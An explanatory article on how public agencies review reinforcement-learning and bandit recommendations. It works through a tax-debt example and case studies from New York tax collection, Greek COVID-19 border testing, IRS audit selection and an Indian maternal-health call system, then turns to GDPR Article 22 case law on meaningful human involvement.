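# Human Review of Reinforcement-Learning Recommendations in Public Agencies

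## Learned policies, recommendations and decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from data which action to take in each situation to maximize its total reward over time. A few public agencies have used it, or simpler related methods, to choose whom to test, audit, call or pursue for a debt. An agency can let the program act on its own, or have it recommend actions and leave the decision to the caseworkers, officers or operators who handle the cases. In human review, these staff check the program's choices, usually before they take effect and sometimes afterwards.

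### A tax debt, step by step

When someone owes a state $1,000 in tax, the collections office can telephone, file a warrant (a legal claim against the debtor's assets), or levy, which means ordering a bank or another third party to hand over the money. New York must file a warrant before it can levy (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012, *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*).

The *state* is what the office knows about the case when it chooses, such as the sum owed, the unanswered calls, and whether a warrant exists. The *action* is the step the office takes next. The *reward* is a number for the result of that step, here the dollars collected minus the cost of the work. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. *Reinforcement Learning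 in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this condition is less strict than it sounds, because the state can always include the case's history. The New York office used about 200 facts about each taxpayer.

A good policy earns a high *discounted return*, the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward now, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. Gazi and colleagues offer a handy reading of it: γ is the chance that the process runs on for another step, so the policy looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, that is 20 months.

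An example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. A debtor has ignored several calls. Another call costs $10 and has a 2 percent chance of bringing in the $1,000 owed, for an average net return of $10. A warrant costs $20 and brings in nothing by itself. A levy the month after costs $30 and works half the time, for an average net return of $470. A rule based only on this month's return would recommend another call. But filing the warrant now has a higher expected return overall, even though it loses $20 this month. Filing now and levying next month returns −20 + 0.95 × 470, or $426.50. Calling again, and filing next month if the call fails, returns 10 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 426.50, or about $407.

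The office does not have those probabilities. A *learned policy* is a rule, trained on data, that picks an action for each situation to raise a long-run total of rewards, and the training data stand in for the missing probabilities. People still choose the rewards and γ. The sum above omits what an emptied bank account does to a household because nobody included it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) observes that choosing the reward often amounts to making public policy. Staff who refuse a recommendation may be reacting to something the reward leaves out.

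### Bandits and exploration

Often an action affects only the case at hand. An inspector's choice of restaurant today, for example, has little effect on the restaurants left for tomorrow. This is called a *bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, or a *contextual bandit* problem if the program also uses facts about each case. It amounts to a Markov decision process that stops after one step.

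Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of possible uses in law and public policy, use a city's bridges and buildings to distinguish bandit problems from those that call for reinforcement learning. Picking the structures most in need of inspection this year is a bandit problem. Planning maintenance over many years calls for reinforcement learning, since a repair now changes the condition of the bridge later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that reinforcement learning fits only where present actions alter later states and the rewards come late, and that a bandit or plain prediction is enough elsewhere. The simpler method is also easier to check, which is partly why one public health jurisdiction chose a bandit to allocate its tests.

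In both bandits and full reinforcement learning, an agency sees results only for the actions it takes. According to Henderson and colleagues, the US Internal Revenue Service audits between 0.5 and 1.1 percent of individual returns in a year, and it learns nothing comparable about the rest. If it audits only the kinds of returns where past audits recovered money, it may never find a new tax shelter. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn its effect, and *exploitation* means choosing the action that already looks best. The simplest way to explore is to act at random in a small share of cases. A more refined method, Thompson sampling, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far.

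Agencies explored long before they had algorithms for it. Brazil's federal comptroller, for example, chose local governments for anti-corruption audits by lottery. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate that targeting the audits with a statistical model would have detected nearly twice as much corruption as the lottery did.

### Score, recommendation, executed action

People often use "the algorithm's decision" for three different things.

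A *risk score* is an estimate about a person or a case. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used by a county in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a regression model fitted to old child-welfare records. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a model whose workings experts can inspect. A score of 17 does not determine what the county should do, so somebody has to supply a rule or a judgement.

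A *recommendation* is an action the policy proposes, which takes effect only if a member of staff adopts it. A recommendation such as "file a warrant" already includes a forecast, a comparison with the other available actions, and the agency's chosen reward. The *executed action* is what the agency did to the debtor. It is an *override* if it differs from the recommendation because a clerk chose otherwise, and an *autonomous decision* if it took effect without any member of staff deciding on the case.

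An accurate forecast can be a bad guide to action. Henderson and colleagues retell a medical case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had treated those patients quickly and thoroughly. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could wait would have made the patients with asthma wait longest. An agency can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, though this takes some care if its own response changes the outcome. To check a recommendation, it has to compare what happened with what would have happened under an action that nobody took.

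Records must also distinguish the recommended action from the executed one. If the system recommends a warrant but a clerk phones the debtor instead and the debtor pays, a file showing only the recommendation will cause the next round of training to attribute the payment to the warrant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the log must include the probability with which the system chose each action, because otherwise both learning from the log and evaluating a policy on it fail. Few case-management systems were built to record these probabilities.

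### From advice to autonomy

Between pure advice and full autonomy there are intermediate arrangements. The table applies four of them to the warrant.

| Arrangement | What the clerk gets | What happens if the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choose freely | A suggested warrant beside the case file | No warrant |
| Staff must give reasons to depart | The same, plus a form to fill in before choosing anything else | No warrant; the case waits |
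| The action runs unless stopped | A notice that the warrant will issue on Friday | The warrant issues |
| The action runs and is audited later | A sample of past warrants to check | The warrant has already issued |

Whether a decision is autonomous depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts. If a warrant is issued automatically because nobody opened the notice, that decision is autonomous, even though a clerk had the power to stop it. An agency can also use different arrangements for different actions, such as sending letters automatically but leaving levies to staff.

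An arrangement may work differently in practice than on paper. If a clerk is free to reject a system's recommendations but accepts every one, the system is almost autonomous. Two quantities describe what happens in practice: the *adherence level*, which is the probability that staff follow a recommendation, and the *effective policy*, which is the mixture of recommended actions and staff's own choices that the agency carries out. High adherence can result from good advice, but also from automation bias, which is giving a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants, or from automation complacency, which is checking too little because the output is usually right.

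The label has consequences in the US federal government, where agencies must list their uses of AI and flag the risky ones. The criterion for flagging changed from systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes in 2024 to those that are "the principal basis" for outcomes in 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost the flag, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can therefore avoid the duties attached to a high-impact system by classing its output as advice, even if staff still use it the same way.

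### Why a learned policy is harder to review than a score

Rewards can arrive long after a recommendation is reviewed. When the clerk sees the recommended warrant, it looks like a waste of $20 because any benefit comes later. In the Brazilian audits the wait can run to years, and the comptroller has to pick all of the next fiscal year's audits before any of them has produced results. Audits of small bodies tend to finish sooner, so the early results mostly describe small bodies. Designers sometimes avoid the wait by rewarding an earlier outcome that they believe leads to the distant one. Reviewers then also have to check whether that belief is right.

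An override also changes what comes after it. A clerk who phones instead of filing the warrant makes a levy impossible next month, so the policy's next recommendation starts from a state that following the last one would have avoided. The value of a warrant also depends on later decisions, because it is worth $426.50 only if somebody carries out the levy. If next month's clerk refuses to levy, the office has spent $20 for nothing, and a reviewer who looks only at the warrant will blame the wrong step. The unit of review is therefore a run of decisions, perhaps by several people, whereas staff can usually review a score by asking whether it was right for a particular family.

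Some recommendations are *exploratory*, meaning that the system proposes an action partly to learn its effect and not because it looks best for the case. To a clerk, an exploratory recommendation can look identical to a mistake. Overriding it may spare the debtor a pointless step, but it also prevents the observation the step was meant to produce. Removing exploration altogether creates another problem, because the algorithm selects its own training data. Henderson and colleagues cite work on predictive policing in which a system could keep returning to the same neighbourhoods even when underlying crime rates were random, and they see the same danger in choosing which factories to inspect for pollution. Yet an agency can hardly explore as freely as an online advertiser does. Gazi and colleagues note that the risk of harming or burdening people limits how much a system may experiment when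 it works with them.

Finally, retraining changes the recommendations. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that developers can let a policy keep learning after launch, freeze it, or retrain it when circumstances change. A clerk who has spent a year learning where the recommendations go wrong may find that knowledge out of date after an update. The data behind the update may include the clerk's own overrides and the behaviour of people with an interest in the result. Henderson and colleagues describe how a group of firms could fight every audit so hard that the algorithm stops selecting firms like them. Gilbert and colleagues add that continued training during use makes it difficult to say who is responsible for what the system has become.

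A system can have some of these difficulties without the others. A policy with no random element that the agency freezes after training makes no exploratory recommendations and gives consistent advice, but its rewards may still arrive late and its recommendations may still alter later states. A bandit largely avoids the problem of altered later states. Risk scores share some of these difficulties, since a model retrained on new cases also learns from the results of its earlier use.

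### What carries over from risk scores

Reinforcement learning is rare in government. Henderson and colleagues called the public sector an "under-explored" field for such methods in 2021, and most of their examples are sketches of what an agency might build. Exact numbers are hard to find. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but Brookings breaks the inventory down by agency and purpose, which does not show how many are learned policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes confirmed deployments elsewhere as involving decisions that repeat at high volume and leave dense logs. Many public decisions do neither, which helps explain why agencies rarely use these methods.

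Most of what researchers know about how staff work with algorithms therefore comes from risk scores, and applying those findings to reinforcement learning requires care. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in public administration and found that 41 percent drew conclusions more general than the system they studied could support. In addition, 31 percent were motivated by one type of system but examined another.

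Findings about attention and trust probably carry over best from scores to learned-policy recommendations. A clerk with a full queue is in much the same position whether the suggestion on the screen came from a regression or a learned policy. If workload, training or screen design changes how closely staff check a score, at least some of those effects likely hold for recommendations too.

Override rates carry over less well from scores to recommended actions. Staff who see a score still choose the action themselves, so it is often unclear whether they followed the score, whereas refusing a recommendation to "file a warrant" is clearly an override. Findings on whether overrides improve outcomes carry over least well. A study of scores can compare each judgement with what later happened in that case. In the tax debt example, a study would have to follow the debtor through the call, the warrant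 and the levy, and estimate what would have happened if the agency had acted differently.

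## How four systems divided the work between policy and staff

The four systems below are described in enough published detail to show, at least in part, who decided what. All four are learned policies, not risk scores. New York's tax office used full reinforcement learning, the Greek government and researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used bandits, and an Indian charity used a hybrid of the two. The IRS study is a simulation on records of past audits, while the other three systems were used on real people.

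### New York: collecting tax debts

Before December 2009, New York's tax collectors took every debtor in the call centre through the same steps: a phone call, then a warrant, then a levy or a deduction from wages. Managers divided cases between the call centre and the field offices with blunt cut-offs, such as sending every business debt above a certain sum to the field. By the time a case reached a field agent, the business had often closed. Miller and colleagues, several of whom worked for the tax department, describe these choices as gut decisions. The learned policy that replaced them picks one of eleven actions for each debtor: a letter, a phone call, a warrant, a wage deduction, a levy, a field visit, one of four transfers to another team or an outside collector, or no action.

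Staff first set the limits by writing about 300 legal and business rules. A program applies these rules to each file and marks every action as allowed or forbidden. One rule requires a warrant before a levy. Another stops letters to a taxpayer who has an active promise to pay within 30 days. The department also supplied the staff hours available in each office and the average time each action takes. Based on past records, the averages were about eight minutes for a phone call and 36 seconds for a warrant.

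The algorithm then looks for the allocation of actions that brings in the most money over time without breaking a limit. Its core is an equation for the long-run value of taking action a on a case in state s:

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ R(s′, a′)

Here r is the money that arrives immediately, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the plan gives the case next. The last term is an average over the possible next states. In ordinary reinforcement learning a′ is the best action available, but in this constrained version it is the action the case gets once staff hours have been divided among all the debtors. A warrant is therefore worth less if nobody will have time to carry out the levy.

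The program solves the equation by repetition, using about a million snapshots of a few hundred thousand taxpayers. A regression splits the taxpayers into segments in which each action has a similar effect. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a total under limits, then distributes the actions across the segments. The program puts the values from that plan back into the right-hand side of the equation and starts again. The first pass counts only immediate money and so undervalues warrants, but each later pass includes one more future step.

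The output is a set of rules that a person can read. Segment 212, for example, covered call-centre cases without a warrant in which the taxpayer had paid no more than a set amount of tax the year before and had at least one source of money that could be levied. The plan assigned 5,103 warrants in this segment and no action in 152 cases. Miller and colleagues saw the condition about a source of money as a sign that the look-ahead was working, because such a source matters only for the later levy.

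Revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, from 2009 to 2010. The department filed 9 percent fewer warrants and served 3 percent fewer levies. According to Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced a warrant or levy.

These figures compare one year with the next, without a control group. Revenue usually grew by 2 to 4 percent a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40–50 million of the gain. Revenue in 2009 was also hard to beat because a new scheme for matching debtors to bank accounts had produced a windfall of levies, and the call centre was short of staff for much of 2010. But the economy was starting to recover, and the department had forecast growth of 3 percent.

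The 22 percent rise in money collected per warrant is somewhat better evidence. Dropping the least promising warrants would by itself raise this average, but it cannot fully explain the increase, because 9 percent fewer warrants at 22 percent more each still comes to about 11 percent more money from warrants in total.

Miller and colleagues do not say whether a collector could depart from the assigned action. They call the system's outputs "recommendations" but report that each week it ran more than 30,000 automated collection actions and gave staff just over 8,000 pieces of work. Abe and colleagues call it a "nearly automated system". So roughly four in five actions appear to have been autonomous decisions. Neither account breaks down the 30,000 by type, so they could be mostly letters or could include many warrants. The mix matters to debtors because a warrant can damage their credit, while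 a letter is a nuisance.

The department left the hardest cases to people. Miller and colleagues write that complex cases need more than a recommendation for the moment, so the system was meant to get them to a field agent quickly. The average age of cases assigned to a field office fell by 9.3 percent, and field revenue rose by 12 percent. In the other cases, staff judgement entered most clearly through the 300 rules. Each rule works like a clerk's override, except that it is written in advance and changes every case it covers instead of just one.

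### Greece: testing travellers at the border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with enough laboratory capacity to test about one arrival in six for COVID-19. From 6 August until the end of October, a system called Eva chose which ones. In the peak months of August and September, it processed forms from about 42,000 households a day and allocated about 5,400 daily tests across 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Each household filled in its form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and genders. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle that repeated every day:

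1. Eva sorts travellers into types, starting from their country. Once a week, a regression looks for regions whose results differ from the rest of the country and splits them off, so "Spain" might become "Madrid" and "Spain outside Madrid". The program could also have used age and gender, but it never found them informative enough to define a type.
2. It estimates the share of infected travellers in each type from the last two weeks of results.
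3. It gives each type an index, which combines the estimated share with the value of learning more about that type.
4. It hands out tests one at a time to the type with the highest index, until it runs out of tests or travellers. Each port has its own daily budget.
5. Laboratories return the results in 24 to 48 hours, and these feed the next estimates.

The second step needs care because only about two travellers in a thousand were infected. One positive among 50 tests from a small country gives a raw rate of 2 percent, which may well be luck. Eva therefore mixed each type's raw rate with the average across all types, as Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, explain:

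estimate = (S × average + n × raw rate) / (S + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests of that type, and S is a weight that the program fits from the data. With an average of 0.2 percent and an invented S of 200, the small country's estimate is 0.56 percent. A large country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate of 2 percent, but its estimate is 1.9 percent because it has many more tests.

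The designers could have used a more complicated model, but officials also had to work with the estimates. Bastani and colleagues tried a gradient boosted machine, a common type of black-box predictor, and added a single made-up positive case from one country. The estimate for a second country fell by 81 percent, and another's rose by 504 percent. Before the change, the second country's estimate had been above 3 percent, high enough to start a discussion about restricting travel.

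In the peak season, Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have with the same number of tests. Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated the comparison from Eva's own results, weighting each one by the inverse of the traveller's chance of being tested. If Eva tested one in ten travellers of a given type, each result counts for ten travellers. This method works only if every type has some chance of being tested, so the exploratory tests also made the evaluation possible.

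Eva's advantage was smaller against better alternatives. Testing travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases, deaths or positive-test rates would have found between 69 and 80 percent of the infections that Eva found in the peak season. Eva's advantage over random testing also shrank in October, when fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test nearly a third of them. Random testing that month would have found 73 percent of Eva's total.

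The system, not a border officer or doctor, chose which travellers to test, a decision Bastani and colleagues call "entirely algorithmic". *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, reports that the calculation started at midnight and the system had to send travellers their codes within five minutes. That left no time for anyone to review individual choices. Health workers then took samples from the selected travellers, who had to isolate for a day or two until the results came.

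Officials and experts made most of the decisions around the algorithm. The Secretary General of Public Health set the number of tests at each port. Lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers advised on what the form could ask, and the designers left out occupation as too invasive, even though it might have helped predict infection. The national committee of experts let laboratories pool samples in groups of five but turned down larger pools and rapid tests.

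Officials also kept control of the travel rules. Travellers from countries on the "grey list" had to show a negative test before arrival, which cut non-essential travel by about 39 percent. Officials used Eva's estimates only to identify candidates for the list. An estimate above 0.5 percent typically led to a discussion with the COVID-19 taskforce, and the Prime Minister's office reviewed and authorized the result. Ten countries went on the list that summer.

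In theory, the designers could have automated this step as well, with a cut-off that balanced infections against lost visitors. But officials would have had to specify exactly how they weighed one against the other, which they found hard, and they preferred to keep some flexibility to consider other factors. The system therefore used the estimates to decide automatically who got a swab, while officials used the same estimates to decide how to treat a whole country.

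### The dispute over exploratory tests

Some people working on Eva at first thought its exploratory tests were wasteful. Tests were scarce, and each one given to a type with a moderate estimated infection rate left one fewer for types with high estimates. The designers replied that when a moderate estimate was based on few tests, the true rate could be high. Eva could also miss a sudden rise in a type it had stopped testing.

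Two charts on the officials' dashboards helped to make this case. The first ranked the types by estimated infection rate, each with a bar showing the probable range of the true rate. A type in the middle with a very long bar might be as risky as those at the top, and testing it would shorten the bar. The second chart showed how many travellers of each type Eva tested and how many it let through. Officials could see that nearly all high-risk arrivals got a test and that each of the other types got only a few.

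The designers also chose a method that was easy to explain. Eva's index gives each type a single fixed number, so an official can see why one type ranks above another. Under Thompson sampling, the allocation would have depended partly on random draws.

The objection would have been right about a cruder algorithm. Results took up to two days, and an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps sending tests to a traveller type whose infection rate is uncertain while the first batch is still in the laboratory. Bastani and colleagues recalculated the allocation for 1 September 2020 using a version with this flaw. It tested more than half of the travellers from a type with about 0.5 infections per thousand, but only about 30 percent of those from a type with nearly 2.9 per thousand. Eva avoided the problem by treating each pending test as if its expected result had already arrived. This leaves the estimate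 unchanged but reduces the uncertainty, so the type's index falls and the next test can go elsewhere. With this correction, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from the riskier type and very few from the safer one.

The evidence that the charts changed people's minds comes from the designers themselves. They had to persuade colleagues and officials who oversaw the whole system. If border staff had been free to refuse individual tests, the designers would also have had to persuade staff at 40 points of entry.

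### The IRS: revenue against measurement

Agencies sometimes need to explore for reasons other than better targeting. The IRS has to recover unpaid tax and also estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay. One estimate put the gap at $441 billion.

To recover money, the IRS should audit the returns that look most suspicious, but to estimate the tax gap it needs a sample that represents everyone, including honest taxpayers. It therefore runs targeted audits and also audits about 15,000 returns a year picked at random within income and tax-credit groups. The random audits also supply the training data for one of the scoring models used to choose returns for targeted audits. Random audits are expensive, and critics object that they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

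*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one bandit algorithm could do both. A model uses 500 facts on each tax return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. The algorithm can pick some of the returns with the highest predicted values outright. It groups returns with similar predicted values into bins, draws bins at random with odds that favour the more valuable ones, and picks a random return from each bin drawn. A setting called α controls how strongly the odds favour the valuable bins.

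The algorithm selects each return with a known probability, so it can weight the results in the same way as the evaluation of Eva. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average if the IRS repeated the exercise many times.

The researchers tried this on random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, the algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late. The table shows four of the methods they compared. "Bias" is the average error in the estimate of average unpaid tax, and "spread" is the estimate's standard deviation across runs.

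| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly the highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draws from bins | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The bin method recovers nearly as much as pure targeting and removes almost all of the bias, but its estimate varies a great deal. Its typical error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of bias and spread, is about 31 percent, the largest in the table. The method that mixes targeted and random choices has a typical error of about 10 percent.

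Henderson and colleagues still prefer it, because unbiased estimates are a policy priority at the IRS and because they consider estimates without that guarantee unacceptable for many public uses. The agency could instead give up $1 million in revenue over the nine years to reduce the spread from 31.0 to 24.5 percent. In this design, officials would decide how much revenue a more reliable estimate is worth and set α accordingly.

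Auditors also influence such a system, because its reward is the adjustment they record. If audits often miss the hidden income of the rich, the algorithm will learn that auditing them yields little. The researchers also tested a method that, like Eva, favours uncertain cases. It audited high earners more often than pure targeting did but recovered no more money, probably because the model's errors were larger for high incomes. The burden of exploration would have fallen mostly on high earners.

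In the simulation, no staff decided whether to accept a proposed audit. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its selection methods, but they did not describe how the agency would divide the decision between the algorithm and its employees.

### SAHELI: deciding which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 percent drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening, but the workers can reach only a few hundred of the many thousands of women each week. A system called SAHELI selected the women they should call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the charity began using SAHELI in April 2022 and that it had benefited more than 350,000 mothers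 by the time the project ended in summer 2025. ARMMAN is not a public agency, but many agencies also have too few staff for their cases.

SAHELI treats the task as a *restless bandit*, in which an option can change even while nobody is choosing it, unlike in an ordinary bandit. Here, a woman may stop listening or start again whether or not anyone calls her. Each week in which she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds counts as engaged and earns a reward of 1. The weekly action is to call her or not, with a limit on the total number of calls.

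Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988 that scores each case separately. Suppose the planner received a small bonus λ for every week in which a woman got no call. The *Whittle index* is the smallest bonus that would make calling and not calling equally good:

W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }

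where Q_λ is the long-run reward with the bonus included. Each week, the system calls the women with the highest indices.

Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 10 to 40 percent and another's from 60 to 70 percent. If only next week mattered, their indices would be 0.3 and 0.1, so the first woman would get the call. A third woman has a 5 percent chance whether or not anyone calls. She would rank first by risk score, but her index is 0 because a call would not help.

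The real index also accounts for later weeks. This can matter a lot because some women miss a few messages and come back on their own, while others never return once they stop. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated a mixture of these two groups and found that a policy based only on the next week could do worse than calling women at random.

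SAHELI calculates each woman's index from estimates of how likely she is to start or stop listening, with and without a call. The first version grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed over time, then assigned new women to clusters using their registration details. A later version used *decision-focused learning*, which trains the prediction model to produce call lists that lead to more listening, even if its individual predictions are less accurate.

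In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested the first version on 23,003 women, divided at random into three groups. In two groups, health workers called about 225 women a week, chosen by the index in one and in order of enrolment in the other. The third group got no extra calls. After seven weeks, the third group had 1,944 "engagement drops", a running total of the weeks lost when women who had been listening at the start stopped, minus the weeks gained when others began. Calls chosen by the index prevented 622 of these, or 32 percent. Calls in order of enrolment prevented 101, which could easily be due to chance.

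The comparison between the two groups that received calls matters most for the algorithm. The index group had 28 percent fewer drops (p = 0.098), which is weaker evidence than the comparison with the group that received no calls (p = 0.044).

A second trial compared the training methods on 9,000 women, again in three groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 engagement drops in the group without calls. Compared with that group, the version trained for accurate predictions prevented 181 drops, and decision-focused learning prevented 560. The large difference between two versions of the same system suggests that how an agency trains a policy can matter as much as whether it uses one.

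More listening does not necessarily improve health, so Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a trial with 34,453 women in 2024 and surveyed some of them after they had given birth. Women who had received calls were more likely to say they were still taking calcium (p = 0.04) and possibly iron (p = 0.10). However, the survey had 23 questions, and chance alone would produce about one difference at the 5 percent level.

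It is less clear what the health workers could change. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses the word "recommend" for the weekly selection of women to call. In the deployed system, the list went automatically to a mobile app, which divided the calls among workers by availability. Verma and colleagues do not say whether a worker could skip a woman on the list or call someone else. The workers did control the conversation, including how to respond to questions or complaints.

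The charity set the limits on the policy. In the 2024 trial, a woman could receive only one of these calls. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change. She also had to have been in the programme for at least three weeks and to have answered a message in the past four. In the 2021 trial, women could also request a call by ringing the charity and hanging up, whatever their index was. Few did, and their requests came to less than a tenth of the number of calls that workers started in either group.

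### Who chose what

Greek grey-listing is the only decision in these four cases for which the published accounts clearly show people considering each recommendation before it took effect. The table lists it separately from Eva's testing decisions.

| System | Who chose the goal | Who set the constraints | Who chose the individual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York tax collection | The tax department, with IBM: long-run revenue | Staff wrote about 300 rules; the department supplied staff hours | The policy, for most actions; it is unclear whether collectors could depart from the rest |
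| Eva, border tests | The designers and the Greek government: infections found | Health officials set test budgets; experts advised on the data and approved the test methods | The policy alone |
| Eva, grey-listing | Greek officials: fewer infected arrivals without losing too much travel | Officials, who declined to fix a cut-off | Officials, using candidates from Eva's estimates |
| IRS audits (simulation) | The researchers: revenue and an unbiased estimate, in line with IRS priorities | The researchers: 600 audits a year | The algorithm, on past returns only |
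| SAHELI calls | The charity and the researchers: weeks of listening | The charity: number of calls and eligibility | The policy chose whom to call; it is unclear whether health workers could change the list |

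## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

The published accounts do not make clear whether New York's tax collectors or ARMMAN's health workers could depart from the policy. In many countries an agency must be able to answer that question, because the law restricts important decisions that a system makes alone more than decisions that people make with a system's advice. The distinction usually depends on *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person must have real influence over a decision, not merely confirm it. The main court cases concern risk scores and other automated systems, but the legal tests do not depend on the type of algorithm, so they apply to learned policies too.

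### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers an automatic levy on someone's bank account, but not an algorithm's choice of which bridges to repair, because that isn't a decision about a person.

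An agency may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards. A tax or benefits office will usually have to rely on such a law. The regulation's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law could authorize.

An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk click "approve" at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), also called *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it a poor score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the company described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It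 added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court asked whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22, and went through the article's three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

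Because the score played a "determining role" in lending, SCHUFA was already making an automated decision when it produced the score, even though a bank formally took the last step. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

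The judgment fits best where one body runs the algorithm and another acts on the output, as when a ministry sends local offices a list of people to investigate. An agency that does both can at least explain its own system, so the worry about a gap is weaker there. The point about reliance still seems to hold, and may hold more strongly for a recommendation than for a score, because a recommendation such as "file a warrant" already names an action, while a bank has to turn a score into one.

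The Court did not set a level of reliance at which advice becomes a decision. Its conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding about how banks behaved (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). The adherence level can therefore become legal evidence. An overall average could mislead, though, because the finding concerned only low scores. Suppose a policy recommends levies for 100 debtors and no action for 900. Staff carry out all 100 levies and also pursue 300 of the other debtors. Overall adherence is 70 percent, which looks like independent judgement even though staff followed every recommendation to impose a levy.

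High adherence also does not show whether staff made the decisions themselves, because they may study each file and still agree with a good policy nearly every time. The Court did not explain how to distinguish such staff from those who never open the file.

### Jobseekers in Austria, drivers at Uber

The closest test of these ideas in a public agency comes from Austria. In 2016 the Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing a system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work, which is a risk score rather than a learned policy. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. According to VOL.AT, the dispute was about whether the tool would significantly influence the decisions of AMS staff.

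On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned an earlier ruling on the Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm and called for a fresh review. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court found the system lawful in September 2025 because advisers kept full authority over the decision. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* notes that advisers could also override the system's assessment.

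Much of the evidence about the advisers' role concerned what they were supposed to do. The Supreme Administrative Court's judgment, *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), describes a guideline under which advisers discuss a jobseeker's wishes, work history, reasons for being unemployed and prospects. The system never launched nationally, so nobody could measure how often advisers across the country would have departed from the score. The ruling therefore offers limited reassurance to an agency whose system is already running and whose logs show that staff almost always follow its recommendations. The AMS gained little from the ruling, because it had already had to delete the data and the project had ended.

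Amsterdam's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in a private-sector case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed with the help of an automated system. Uber employees had taken part in the decisions, but Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the court did not find their input meaningful, partly because they did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome the system suggested. The power to override the system was decisive in Austria, but under the Dutch court's reasoning, staff must also know enough to use that power.

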